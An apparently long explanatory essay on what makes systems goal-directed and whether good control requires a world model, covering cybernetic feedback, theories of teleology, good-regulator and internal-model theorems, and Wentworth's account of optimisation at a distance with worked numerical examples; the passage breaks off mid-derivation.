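With *k* at 0.5, the error shrinks from 8 degrees to 4, 2 and 1. With *k* at 2.5, the machine turns too far each time, and the error grows from 8 to −12, 18 and −27. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. The researchers suggested that the cerebellum controls the feedback.

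On this account, nothing in the future has to act on the present, because the torpedo turns in response to sound reaching it now. But the word "goal" covers both the ship and the collision. The ship exists and makes noise, but the collision hasn't happened yet, so it can't send signals. Rosenblueth and colleagues write that "some signals from the goal are necessary at some time", which makes sense only if "goal" means the ship.

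### A cat at an empty hole

Taylor (1950), an early critic, worried in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* that we can't identify the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes. Philosophers also associate him and Israel Scheffler with a more damaging objection about missing objects.

A cat crouching at an empty mouse hole is waiting for a mouse just as much as a cat at an occupied hole is. Yet the 1943 definition requires a final condition that relates the cat to some other object, and signals from that object. At the empty hole, there is no such object and no signals.

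Some cats may be responding to the smell of a mouse that has since left, but a child who waits up for Santa Claus can't be responding to a signal from Santa, who has never sent one. The fact that the cat would pounce if a mouse came out also doesn't explain what makes it count as waiting for a mouse in particular. It would also pounce on a vole or a toy, and it would drink a saucer of cream if someone pushed one through the hole.

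The objection no longer holds if the cat has an internal state that represents catching a mouse. That state exists now, so it can affect the cat's muscles now, and it can be about a mouse whether or not there is one. Engineers use something similar. The logo of the Control Systems Group (1989), an association of researchers who study control in living things, shows a comparator that subtracts a sensor's signal from a "reference signal". The system then acts on the difference, so the reference signal can affect its behavior even though the goal state does not yet exist.

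However, this assumes that the internal state is about a mouse, which is what we wanted to explain. Suppose an electronic thermostat has a reference signal of 2 volts and a sensor that produces 0.1 volts per degree. The room will settle at 20 degrees. If someone replaces the sensor with one that produces 0.2 volts per degree, the room will settle at 10. Either the thermostat now has a different goal, or it has the same goal and is failing to reach it. The 2-volt signal doesn't determine which, and it might not even be about the room. Yin argues in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior* that organisms are collections of feedback systems that control their own perceptual inputs, which would suggest that a goal is about the sensor's reading.

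### Effects that selection favoured

Selected functions seem well suited to goals, because a function is a kind of effect. On Millikan's theory, a directive state represents the outcome that its consumer has the function of producing in response to it. Millikan calls states that are both directive and descriptive "pushmi-pullyu representations" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A bee's dance, for example, represents where the nectar is and directs other bees to go there. Thirst may also do both, by representing a shortage of water and directing the animal to drink.

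On Papineau's theory, a belief gets its content partly from the desire behind the action it guides, so the desire must get its content in some other way. He says a desire is for the effect that led past selection, including learning, to favour the ability to form that desire.

Critics have looked for desires that selection could not have favoured for their effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of John, who wants to bury his broken iPhone under a magnolia tree. Presumably nobody has wanted this before, so selection has had no chance to favour the desire. A desire for sunny weather may be common, but it has never made the sun come out. Papineau could reply that these desires are made of concepts, such as "bury" and "sunny", which get their content from simpler beliefs and desires. This is plausible, though he would have to show that the simpler states can supply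 all the concepts we need.

### Outcomes that behaviour returns to

We could ignore history and look at what a system does when something disturbs it. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* describes the philosopher Ernest Nagel's version of this approach. Behaviour is plastic if it can reach the same state from different starting points or by different routes, and persistent if it adjusts when something threatens to prevent that state. The goal is the state that behaviour reaches or maintains in this way. For example, a mammal's blood is about 90% water. If the animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys and muscles change how much water they remove from the blood or release into it, until the blood returns to that level. On this account, Swampman would have goals from the moment he formed.

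A marble in a bowl also passes the test, since it rolls to the bottom from any side and returns if someone pushes it. Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring certain variables to be independent. On one interpretation, a system needs at least two independent forces that restore its goal. The blood has two, the kidneys and the muscles, while the marble has only gravity. But Bedau points out that a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet beneath it also has two, and adding the magnet doesn't give it a goal. He finds that several other conditions fail too, and concludes that the mistake is trying to define goals without mentioning value. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, also look for a standard in the present organism, and base it on how the organism maintains itself. This would exclude the marble, which does nothing to maintain itself.

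Broken systems are a further problem because they may persistently return to the wrong state. On Nagel's account, the thermostat with the new sensor has the goal of keeping the room at 10 degrees. *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* (Babcock and McShea, 2023) gives a living example from the biologist Michael Levin. If an experimenter cuts off a flatworm's head and tail and alters the electrical state of what remains, the worm can grow back with a head at each end. It does so again after later cuts, although its genes haven't changed. Judged by persistence, the tissue now has the goal of growing two heads, whereas selected function implies that it is malfunctioning, because it should grow only one.

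### Guidance from outside

The biologist Daniel McShea accepts that persistence and plasticity are the marks of a goal-directed system, but thinks that something outside the guided thing produces them. He calls it a field, meaning any larger physical structure that surrounds a thing and can direct it. Babcock and McShea (2021), in *An externalist teleology*, give the example of a torpedo that a current has pushed off course. It finds its way back because it is still within range of the ship's sound. The torpedo's electronics are necessary, but they contain no information about where the ship is, so on this view the sound guides the torpedo, and no internal goal is needed. They also count a ball in a bowl as goal-directed, though only minimally.

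The empty mouse hole is as much a problem for this view as it was for the 1943 paper, because there is no mouse to produce a field. According to *Field goals*, which presents the same theory, a sunflower's head would stop moving without the sun's rays because it would have no direction. But Smith's imaginary super-sunflower keeps turning in the shade, where the sun's rays can't be guiding it.

Babcock and McShea answer that, in people, wants and intentions are fields too. Someone who intends to buy bread may start thinking about car keys and traffic, but the intention keeps bringing those thoughts back to bread. The intention is external to the thoughts it guides, though not to the person. They could say the same about the cat's desire for a mouse. This may describe well how a desire directs attention, but it makes the goal a state inside the cat again and doesn't explain why that state is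 about a mouse.

The field also poses a problem when it is present, because the same field can serve opposite goals. Babcock and McShea consider an organism that moves towards light until a gene switches, and then moves away from it. They treat this as two systems, with the light guiding the movement and some larger structure inside the organism guiding the gene. But the light is the same before and after the switch, so it can't determine whether the organism's goal is to approach it or avoid it. Their example of dung beetles has the same difficulty. A beetle uses the Milky Way to keep rolling its ball straight away from the dung pile, where other beetles might steal it, but nothing about the Milky Way favours leaving the pile.

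### Mars, circles and saccharin

Three cases help to separate these accounts. The first is walking on Mars, which many people want someone to do but nobody has yet done. The second is squaring the circle, which mathematicians proved impossible in the nineteenth century. The third is an animal whose food has always combined sweetness with energy, until an experimenter offers it saccharin, which is sweet but supplies no energy.

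| What fixes the goal | A person on Mars | Squaring the circle | Sweetness or energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function of a directive state (Millikan) | Can be a goal, through a derived function | Can be a goal, if its parts have content | Both are functions |
| Selected effect of a desire (Papineau) | Can be a goal, by combining concepts | Can be a goal, by combining concepts | Sweet food, as the more immediate effect |
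| Persistence | Can be a goal, if people correct failed attempts | Not a goal, as behaviour never approaches it | Whichever the animal would pursue if they came apart |
| External field (McShea) | Can be a goal only if wants are fields | Can be a goal only if wants are fields | The field doesn't distinguish them |

Millikan can treat the Mars plan like a bee's dance for a place where no bee has been. Selection favoured a general ability to make plans, and a new plan gets its function from that ability. For bees, we can state the rule that matches each dance to a place without mentioning what the dance means. Nobody has done this for human plans, and we can't say that a plan's function is to produce whatever it represents, because that would be circular.

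Persistence is a reasonably good test of whether a rocket company has a goal such as reaching Mars. Engineers whose rocket explodes will change the design and try again, which suggests that they are aiming at something. But the same changes might also make the company richer, so to tell which goal they are pursuing, we would need to know what the engineers would do if reaching Mars conflicted with making money.

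Squaring the circle with ruler and compass is impossible, so someone who tries never gets any closer, and may stop only on finding a construction that contains an unnoticed mistake. If a goal is the state where behaviour ends up, that person's goal was the mistaken construction, which is not what they were trying to produce. Defining the goal as whatever outcome would count as success doesn't help, because no possible outcome would. Trisecting any given angle with ruler and compass is also impossible, so the two goals would have the same content, although nobody who understands them would confuse them. Representing goals by combining concepts avoids this problem, because the concepts "circle" and "angle" differ even if neither goal is achievable.

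The saccharin case shows that selected functions leave open what an appetite is for. Selection favoured the animal's appetite because it led to both sweet food and energy. On Papineau's notion of a specific function, the appetite is for the more immediate effect, getting sweet food. But selection favoured getting sweet food as a means of getting energy, so if we extended Neander's condition from perception to goals, the appetite would be for energy.

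The experiment seems more decisive if the animal keeps choosing saccharin even when it is short of energy, because that shows its behaviour is directed at sweetness. If it loses interest, we still have to decide whether it wanted energy all along or has learned to want something else.

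## Whether steering requires a world model

An animal that wants sweet food still has to find some, and its goal doesn't explain how it does. It might have a world model, meaning internal structure from which one can predict what actions will do to the environment. Or it might manage without one, as Brooks thought his robots did. Several researchers have offered proofs that good control requires a model, but they mean very different things by "model". *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) reports that people now apply the term "world model" to learned simulators, video generators and systems that predict observations and actions together. It adds that a model need only capture the properties that matter for its purpose.

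### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider a system in some state S, a regulator that takes an action R, and an outcome Z that depends on both. When a hunter shoots at a pheasant, for example, the outcome depends on the bird's flight and the wind as well as on what happens in the hunter's brain. They count a regulator as successful if it makes the outcome vary as little as possible, which they measure by its entropy:

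H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Suppose it is 0 degrees outside on half of all days and 10 degrees on the rest, and a heater can make a room either 10 or 20 degrees warmer than outside. A regulator that adds 20 degrees on cold days and 10 on mild ones keeps the room at 20 degrees every day, so the entropy of the room's temperature is zero.

Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest optimal regulator's action is always a function of the system's state. Suppose instead that on one cold day in ten, the regulator added only 10 degrees. The room would be at 10 degrees on 5% of days, and the entropy would be 0.29 bits. Making two outcomes more unequal in probability always lowers the entropy, so a regulator that produces different outcomes from the same state can't be optimal. An optimal regulator could still vary its action without affecting the outcome, for instance by choosing at random between gas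 and electric heaters that warm the room equally. Conant and Ashby accept that such a regulator is optimal without being a model, but call it unnecessarily complex.

Conant and Ashby concluded that the brain must model its environment if it is a successful and efficient regulator. But they proved only that the regulator's actions correspond to the system's states. If the same action were best in every state, a regulator that always took it would count as a model. Their theorem also judges regulation by how low the entropy of the outcomes is, which doesn't guarantee that the outcomes are good. If a room is at 5 degrees every day, its temperature has zero entropy, but the room is still too cold.

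Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that making a model usually means working out a system's variables or structure from information about it. In Conant and Ashby's proof, the regulator sees the system's state directly, so it has nothing to work out. Wentworth first supposes that the regulator has only some data about the system and tries to maximise expected utility. Its best action then depends only on the probabilities of the possible states given the data. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* also allows for imperfect knowledge and for chance in how the outcome is produced. But this shows only that the regulator behaves as if it first estimated the state, not that it does.

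Wentworth adds a memory to get a model inside the regulator. Suppose a caretaker looks at the weather in the morning and leaves a note for a colleague, who decides in the evening whether to heat a building overnight. If heating is worthwhile whenever the chance of frost is above 30%, the caretaker need only write "heat" or "don't heat". But if the colleague may instead have to decide whether to cover some plants, which is worthwhile above 60%, the note must also distinguish a 40% chance of frost from an 80% chance. If the colleague might face a decision with a threshold between any two probabilities, even the shortest adequate note has to give the exact chance of frost.

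In general, the memory must correspond one-to-one with the probability distribution over S given the data. It has to distinguish sets of data that give different distributions, because some later task calls for different actions, but distinguishing sets that give the same distribution would waste space. Such a memory is much closer to what people mean by a model, though the result requires optimal decisions, a memory that holds as little as possible and a wide enough range of later tasks. It also models the system's state rather than how actions affect that state. The caretaker doesn't explain in the note why heating protects a building from frost, because the colleague already knows.

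### Cancelling a steady disturbance

Conant and Ashby thought it primitive for a regulator to respond only to its own errors. A cow produces more heat if its blood cools, but its skin usually senses cold air first, so the cow can act before its blood cools. Many controllers do rely on errors, however, and in 1976 Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved a separate result about them for linear systems, called the internal model principle. If a controller eventually eliminates an error despite a lasting disturbance, and still does so when the controlled system changes slightly, it must respond to the error and contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance.

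The standard example is a constant disturbance. Suppose a room would be at 12 degrees without heating, each unit of heat adds 1 degree, and the target is 20. A controller that supplies 3 units for every degree of error settles at 18 degrees, because an error of 2 degrees produces the 6 units needed to stay there. It can't hold the room at 20 because it supplies no heat when the error is zero.

An integrator adds up past errors instead. Suppose that each hour it sets

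new heat = old heat + 0.5 × error

The error then falls from 8 degrees to 4, 2 and 1, and the heat rises towards 8 units. Once the error is gone, the controller keeps supplying 8 units because it has stored that value. If the heater weakens so that each unit adds only 0.8 degrees, the controller raises the heat to 10 units and the error disappears again. With the weakened heater, a controller that always supplied 8 units would leave the room at 18.4 degrees.

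When there is no error, the integrator's stored value stays constant, as the disturbance does, and in this sense the integrator contains a copy. If the room's unheated temperature fell by 1 degree every hour, the integrator would lag behind and leave a permanent error of 2 degrees. A second integrator could remove this error by making the heat rise steadily. A daily temperature cycle would require a component that oscillates every 24 hours. In each case, when there is no error, the controller has to produce the right output by itself, much as Smith's super-sunflower has to keep turning in the shade.

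The controller therefore models how the disturbance changes over time, but it doesn't need to contain anything about walls, windows or weather. The number it stores doesn't record the weather either, since it was 8 with the good heater and 10 with the weak one on equally cold days. If the number represents anything, it is probably how much heat the room needs.

### Coping with changed conditions

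An agent that has to cope with many kinds of change may need to know more about causes. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies an agent for which how good a decision is depends on the environment. The environment changes through an intervention on one or more variables, or through a random choice between such interventions. The agent knows what changed, but has to decide well without practice under the new conditions. The paper's example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects.

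Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent chooses optimally after every such change, its choices are almost always enough to work out a causal model. The model covers everything that affects the payoff, and includes the probabilities of events and which events cause which.

The proof uses the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent takes an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not. Someone makes rain certain with probability *q* and otherwise leaves the weather alone. If the usual chance of rain is *p*, the total chance is *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*. If the agent starts taking the umbrella when *q* reaches 0.375, then *p* is 0.2, because 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5. One can then repeat the test after lowering the air pressure. The agent will switch at a different point if low pressure causes rain. It won't if someone has only pushed down the needle of a barometer, even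 though the needle may predict rain just as well as the pressure does in ordinary weather.

If the agent isn't quite optimal, the recovered probabilities are slightly wrong and some weak causal links may be missing. When the shortfall in payoff is small, the error grows in proportion to it. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to choose well after these changes.

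This is a much richer sense of "model" than Conant and Ashby's, but the agent has to cope with changes to every relevant variable, including ones it can't observe. The result also has exceptions in finely balanced cases, such as when a variable affects how much the payoff varies but never its average. More importantly for steering, the theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as whether to take an umbrella, which has no effect on the rain. Richens and Everitt expect the proof could be extended to decisions that do affect the environment.

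### Recovering a model from behaviour

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that do change their environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent can see the current state, and for each goal it follows a fixed rule for choosing actions. A goal might be to reach the kitchen eventually and then turn on the dishwasher, or to complete either of two such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent's failure rate, δ, limits how far it falls short of the best possible agent on goals up to a given depth, *n*. If δ is 0.1, its chance of achieving any such goal is at least 90% of the best possible chance.

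Here a world model is an estimate, for every state and action, of the probability *P* that the action leads to each possible next state. Richens and colleagues prove that one can recover such estimates from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

√[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The proof gives the agent goals that work like bets. Suppose that pushing a certain door opens it 30% of the time. We ask a robot to push the door 10 times. It succeeds if it first moves left and the door opens at most *r* times, or if it first moves right and the door opens more than *r* times. If *r* is 2, the chance of at most 2 openings is 38%, so the robot should first move right. If *r* is 3, the chance of at most 3 openings is 65%, so it should first move left. From this switch, we can infer that the door opens between about 26% and 35% of the time. With 100 pushes, the switch would come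 at 30 and narrow the range to between 29.6% and 30.6%.

A less than optimal robot may switch too early or too late, which makes the estimate less exact. For a true probability of 0.3, the theorem gives these limits on the error:

| Depth of goals | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

So an agent that does only half as well as possible at very long tasks must still encode quite accurate probabilities. But relative errors can still be large for rare events. If something happens with probability 0.001, an agent with goals of depth 100 and δ of 0.1 could be wrong by nearly 0.005, almost five times the true probability.

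Short-sighted agents are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent's goals concern only the next state, its choices can't be used to usefully narrow down any of the probabilities. A robot that has to reach the kitchen in one step needs to know only that going left is more likely to work than going right. It would go left whether the chances were 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.02 and 0.01. An ordinary thermostat isn't covered either, because the theorem is about agents that can achieve many different goals.

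In an experiment, Richens and colleagues trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average. The average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agents became able to achieve deeper goals.

The theorem's conclusion may be partly built into its assumptions, since an agent that does well on goals about how often a door opens must encode how often it opens. But the proof doesn't require the agent to be good at every possible goal. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that simpler goals also suffice. For example, one can ask a robot for either one opening or *s* failures in a row. If it prefers the failures when *s* is 3 but the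 opening when *s* is 4, its choices show that the door opens between about 28% and 32% of the time.

Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below 0.5. Without this limit, an agent could decide its first move by tossing a coin and still do at least half as well as possible on these either-or goals, but its choices would reveal nothing.

More surprisingly, the theorem still holds if the agent can't see which state it is in, or even tell any two states apart. The goals have no time limit, so a robot that can't see the door can wander at random until it has pushed the door often enough. It only has to make the right bet with its first move, and it may achieve the goal without knowing that it has. This weakens the theorem's connection with steering, because the robot needs knowledge to place the bet but can reach the door without any. Cifuentes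 suggests that the result might fail if speed mattered.

### Regulators interpreted as having beliefs

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a theorem that applies to thermostats. The theorem assumes only that some combined states of the regulator and its environment count as good, and that there is a "regulating set" of these good states that the system never leaves once it is in one of them.

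Suppose a room warms by 1 degree per step when its heating is on and cools by 1 degree when it is off. The thermostat turns the heating off at 21 degrees or above, and on at 18 or below. If temperatures from 18 to 21 are good, the system can go through this cycle for ever:

on, 18 → on, 19 → on, 20 → off, 21 → off, 20 → off, 19 → on, 18

These six combinations are a regulating set. Virgo and colleagues interpret each state of the thermostat as a belief that the room is in one of the states paired with it in the set. When the heating is on, the thermostat "believes" that the room is at 18, 19 or 20 degrees, and when the heating is off, that it is at 19, 20 or 21.

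These beliefs change as a reasonable person's might. Someone who knows that the room is at 18, 19 or 20 degrees and that the heating is on will expect 19, 20 or 21 next. If the sensor then registers 21, they will conclude that the room is at 21, which fits the belief paired with "off". The thermostat's belief is vaguer than the person's, but Virgo and colleagues allow for forgetting. They prove that beliefs defined this way update consistently if and only if the system never leaves the set. The beliefs can be false. If someone turns the heating on by hand at 21 degrees, the thermostat "believes" that the room is at 20 or below, and the room overshoots to 22.

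The theorem applies even to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" about the door never changes, unlike a detective's beliefs, which change with every new clue. Virgo and colleagues call the doorstop's model trivial, and they account for simple robots that seem to do without models in the same way. Because the theorem allows these robots' models to be trivial, it doesn't show that Brooks was wrong about them.

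Virgo and colleagues accept that these beliefs depend partly on an observer, who chooses what to treat as the agent, which states are good and which regulating set to use. They follow Dennett's intentional stance here. They mention that the good states chosen for an organism could stand in for a hypothesis about its evolutionary history. Someone who accepts selected functions could use them to determine which states are good, leaving less to the observer. But the environment would still be undetermined. If the thermostat could regulate an aquarium, or a computer simulation connected to its sensor, the theorem would equally allow us to interpret it as having a model of either.

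### From prediction to reference

A system may encode enough information to predict a distant state of the world without having any internal state that refers to it. Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that an agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model for purposes such as planning. An agent could be just an enormous table listing the best action for every goal and history. We could work out that the door opens 30% of the time by finding where the entries switch from "right" to "left", but the agent has no separate estimate of this probability that it could consult or correct. The table carries information about the door, as tree rings carry information about a tree's age. If training selected the entries because they worked, a consumer theorist might say that each one represents the best action for some goal, but that wouldn't make any of them represent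 the door's probability of opening.

The theorem also leaves little room for misrepresentation. If the door becomes stiff and opens only 10% of the time, the old table will do badly, and the theorem no longer guarantees that it encodes an accurate model. Yet a false belief is still about the thing it is wrong about. Richens and colleagues describe a variation in which the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own world model, which may be false, and the same method recovers that model. This allows for misrepresentation, but only by assuming that the agent has a model.

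These results also leave the distality problem unsolved. Cifuentes points out that if goals concern observations instead of states of the world, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. An agent whose goal is for a sensor to read 20 may not need to know anything about the room. So the theorem yields a model of distant states only because it assumes goals about distant states, and it can't explain what makes those goals distal. Wentworth's result has a similar limitation. A memory that the thermostat's strip was bent corresponds to one probability that the room was warm and another that the strip was warm, but this correspondence doesn't determine whether the memory is about the room or the strip.

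Prediction also does not determine which particular thing a state refers to. The robot's model, like the ant's home vector, would work just as well if someone replaced the door with an exact copy. A visitor can also refer to the door, and wonder what is behind it, without knowing how often it opens.

Better evidence of representation would be an internal state that the system uses in place of the distant thing. Richens and Everitt discuss a language model that learned to predict moves in Othello. When researchers altered the internal pattern that tracked the board, the model changed its predictions to suit the altered board, even when that board was unlike any from its training. This suggests that the model uses the pattern as a stand-in for the board, which we couldn't have learned just by finding information about the board in the model. But the model had only received lists of moves, and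 the moves so far determine where the pieces are. The pattern could therefore be about a board or about a complicated property of the list, and the model's predictions would be the same in either case.

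## Optimisation at a distance

Proofs that an agent encodes a model of its surroundings don't show how far its influence extends. In 2022 Wentworth proposed an account of steering that uses only causes and probabilities, so applying it doesn't require deciding what any internal state represents.

### Layers between agent and target

Wentworth pictures the world as a causal graph, which has a point for every variable and an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly affects. The temperature of a room at noon and its temperature at one o'clock are separate variables, so the arrows always run forwards in time and never form a loop. We can draw a boundary around some of the points and call whatever is inside it the agent. The arrows that enter the boundary are the agent's observations, and the arrows that leave it are its actions. The agent optimises a variable if its actions steer that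 variable towards particular values.

Wentworth sees three difficulties with this simple picture:

1. We could draw the boundary around a rock. If someone asked what the rock was optimising, we could answer that it "wants" to do whatever it does.
2. Far too many arrows cross the boundary. Air molecules constantly bump into a person's skin and hair, but we wouldn't call every bump an observation or an action.
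3. It is often unclear where the boundary belongs. Drivers may think of the car as part of themselves, and people who lose a limb may stop thinking of it as theirs.

He answers all three by counting only the optimisation of things far from the agent. Two parts of the graph are far apart if many layers of variables lie between them, with each layer affecting only the next. When someone plans a party, for example, the layers might be the states of the world at each moment between sending the invitations and the party.

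There are usually many ways to draw the layers. A reader objected that light from a star reaches the eye in a single step, although the star is light years away. Wentworth replied that we can divide the journey into as many steps as we like, and that it only feels like one because the light changes so little on the way. This is a fair reply, but it means that the number of layers can't be what matters. How much of the agent's influence survives the journey doesn't depend on how finely we divide it.

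### The rock and the bacterium

A person put in an untidy room may tidy it, while a rock would leave it much as it was. The rock may optimise its own behaviour, but Wentworth excludes it from optimisation at a distance because it has little effect on anything far from it.

A bacterium seems to be a counterexample, because the sugar it follows is right next to it. In the podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (AXRP, 2022), Wentworth describes how *E. coli* finds sugar. Molecules on the cell's surface gain phosphate groups when they detect sugar and lose them at a steady rate. If the concentration stays high, the number of phosphate groups falls back to its usual level, so the cell detects changes rather than amounts. The bacterium keeps swimming while the concentration rises. When the concentration falls, it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Each measurement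 is very noisy, but bacteria in a tray still gather around a sugar cube quite quickly.

Wentworth answers that the bacterium's target is its own future state. Its position a minute from now is far from its current action, because a minute of swimming and tumbling lies in between. He says the same about people, who often act for their future selves.

The difficulty is that a rock could be described as optimising for remaining a rock, since it reliably persists over time. Wentworth accepts that his account gives only some of the necessary conditions for being an optimiser, and that it leaves out robustness to changes in the environment. Adding that condition would help distinguish rocks from optimisers. If someone moves a bacterium, it heads for the sugar from its new position, but a chipped rock doesn't regrow the missing piece.

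### The Telephone Theorem

To deal with the air molecules, Wentworth needs a way to tell which interactions matter far away. He uses a result from *The Telephone Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021), where he argues that over enough steps, information either passes on almost perfectly or disappears. The theorem is named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. The words are usually wrong by the end, but one may still be able to guess how long the message was, because each player passes on the length fairly reliably.

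Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan, in *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a critical review of his work, give an exact version. Suppose that X₀ → X₁ → X₂ → … is a Markov chain, which means that each variable is connected with earlier ones only through the one just before it. The variables must be either discrete or continuous with a probability density, and the proof also assumes that X₁ carries a finite amount of information about X₀. Then for every layer *t* there is a summary *f*ₜ(Xₜ) such that:

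1. P(X₀ | Xₜ) = P(X₀ | *f*ₜ(Xₜ)), so the summary keeps everything that the layer reveals about X₀; and
2. as *t* grows, the summary converges in probability to a fixed random variable, so the chance that it differs noticeably from that limit shrinks to zero.

The proof uses the data-processing inequality, which implies that the information about X₀ can't increase from one layer to the next. Since it also can't fall below zero, it must settle at some level. Once it is close to that level, each further step loses almost nothing, so someone who knows Xₜ and someone who knows Xₜ₊₁ will assign almost the same probabilities to the values of X₀. Those probabilities can serve as the summary.

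A sealed box of gas shows what such a summary might contain. Collisions soon wipe out information about where each molecule was, but the energy, the number of molecules and the volume stay the same. So only these three quantities, or equivalently the temperature, density and pressure, help predict the gas's state a long time ahead.

Wentworth calls a quantity that is equal in neighbouring layers a deterministic constraint. The constraint may hold only in the limit, as he shows with pieces of string. Suppose we cut two strings to match an original, discard the original, cut two more to match each of those, and so on, with a typical error of 1 millimetre per cut. No string exactly matches the one it was copied from, but the errors partly cancel in each generation's average length. That average typically differs from the original length by about 0.71 millimetres after one round and 0.87 after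 two, and this typical error never exceeds 1 millimetre. If we cut only one string each round, the typical error would reach 10 millimetres after 100 rounds and keep growing.

The theorem applies to whole layers of the world rather than to a single wire or listener. A layer has to include everything that carries information forward, including memories. If you mishear something, you can ask the speaker to repeat it next week, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, because the speaker's memory is part of the layer and has kept the information.

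*Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, an appendix to the review, points out that the theorem puts no limit on the size of the summary. If every layer copied the previous one exactly, the summary would contain everything. Wentworth had sometimes cited the theorem as showing that distant things interact only through a small summary, but he has since accepted that he claimed too much. The theorem also concerns an infinite chain, while parties and sugar cubes are a finite distance away. One reader's self-described "uncharitable summary" was that the mathematics is close to a tautology, since a quantity that can't rise or go below zero can't keep falling by much.

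### Actions and observations as summaries

Wentworth uses the theorem to redefine actions and observations. An agent's actions are the part of its output that affects distant things, and its observations are the information from distant things that reaches it. Most collisions between air molecules and skin then count as neither, because they affect distant things only through a few quantities such as temperature and pressure.

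The agent's boundary also matters less on this definition. If the summary changes little from one layer to the next, it makes little difference whether we draw the boundary at the driver's hands or at the car's wheels. In both cases, the summary that reaches the destination consists of the car's route and speed.

This is a plausible description of driving, but it relies on the summary being small, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. We also can't judge what belongs in the summary by physical size. A virus that enters someone's nose may affect a whole city, and Wentworth agrees that small things can have large effects. Moreover, the theorem is about the information that successive layers carry about one fixed starting point. As a reader noted, this doesn't imply that we can ignore most details of nearby things when predicting many different distant things.

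A summary would be a more useful definition of an agent's actions if different observers agreed on it. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents that make the same predictions about their observations but explain them with different hidden variables. The paper gives conditions that guarantee one agent's hidden variables are a function of the other's, so that translation between them is possible.

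### The dynamic-programming objection

When the researcher Adam Shimi first suggested that optimisation far away might be important, Wentworth thought of an objection. Dynamic programming is a method for working backwards from the value of distant outcomes to the value of present actions. If an agent cares about a distant outcome X, with utility *u*(X), we can define the utility of each action A as

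*u*′(A) = E[*u*(X) | do(A)]

which is the average utility of the outcome when the agent does A. Suppose a good party is worth 10 and a bad one 0, and the party will be good with probability 0.8 if the host sends invitations and 0.1 otherwise. Sending them then has a utility of 8 and not sending them a utility of 1. A host who cared only about sending invitations, with these utilities, would do exactly the same as one who cared about the party. So it seems that distance makes no difference.

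Wentworth replies that we can redescribe any optimisation of something distant as optimisation of something nearby, but we can't always do the reverse. Suppose a host always writes invitations in green ink, although the colour has no effect on the party. We can say that the host values green ink, but we can't derive this from the value of the party, because all colours lead to equally good parties and so must have the same *u*′.

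This reply also shows why noise matters. When noise erases more of the differences between actions before they reach the target, that target can explain fewer patterns of behaviour, so finding one that fits tells us more. Wentworth acknowledged that he hadn't yet shown that some real systems optimise at a distance and others don't. The reply also doesn't establish what the target is. If what happens at the party matters to the host only through photographs of it, a utility for good photographs may explain the invitations as well as a utility for a good party.

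### Bits of optimisation

Wentworth measures how much a system steers something by comparing the actual distribution of outcomes with a baseline distribution, the one we would expect without the optimiser. The number of bits of optimisation is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them:

D = Σ p(x) log₂ [ p(x) / b(x) ]

where p(x) is the actual probability of outcome x and b(x) is its baseline probability. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same, and it is never negative.

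Suppose a marble is equally likely to be in any of 16 slots in a box. Someone turns the box on its side and shakes it, so that the marble is equally likely to end up in any of the 4 slots at the bottom. Each of those slots now has a probability of 1/4 instead of 1/16, so D = log₂ 4 = 2 bits, where each bit halves the number of slots the marble could be in.

The number of bits of optimisation can fall with distance but cannot rise. Suppose a sender passes the word "yes" or "no" along a line of messengers, each of whom reverses the message 10% of the time. The sender always says "yes", whereas in the baseline the sender tosses a coin to choose. Always saying "yes" provides 1 bit of optimisation, because it raises the probability that the sender says "yes" from 0.5 to 1.

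The first messenger passes on "yes" with probability 0.9, while the baseline probability is still 0.5. The divergence is

0.9 log₂ (0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂ (0.1/0.5) = 0.53 bits

After two messengers, a "yes" still arrives as "yes" if neither or both reverse it, which has a probability of 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. Only 0.32 bits are left after two messengers, and less than 0.01 bits after ten.

To prove the general result, write D(X₀) for the bits applied to the sender's choice and D(X₁) for the bits applied to what the first messenger says. We can split the divergence for both together in two ways:

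D(X₀, X₁) = D(X₀) + D(X₁|X₀)

D(X₀, X₁) = D(X₁) + D(X₀|X₁)

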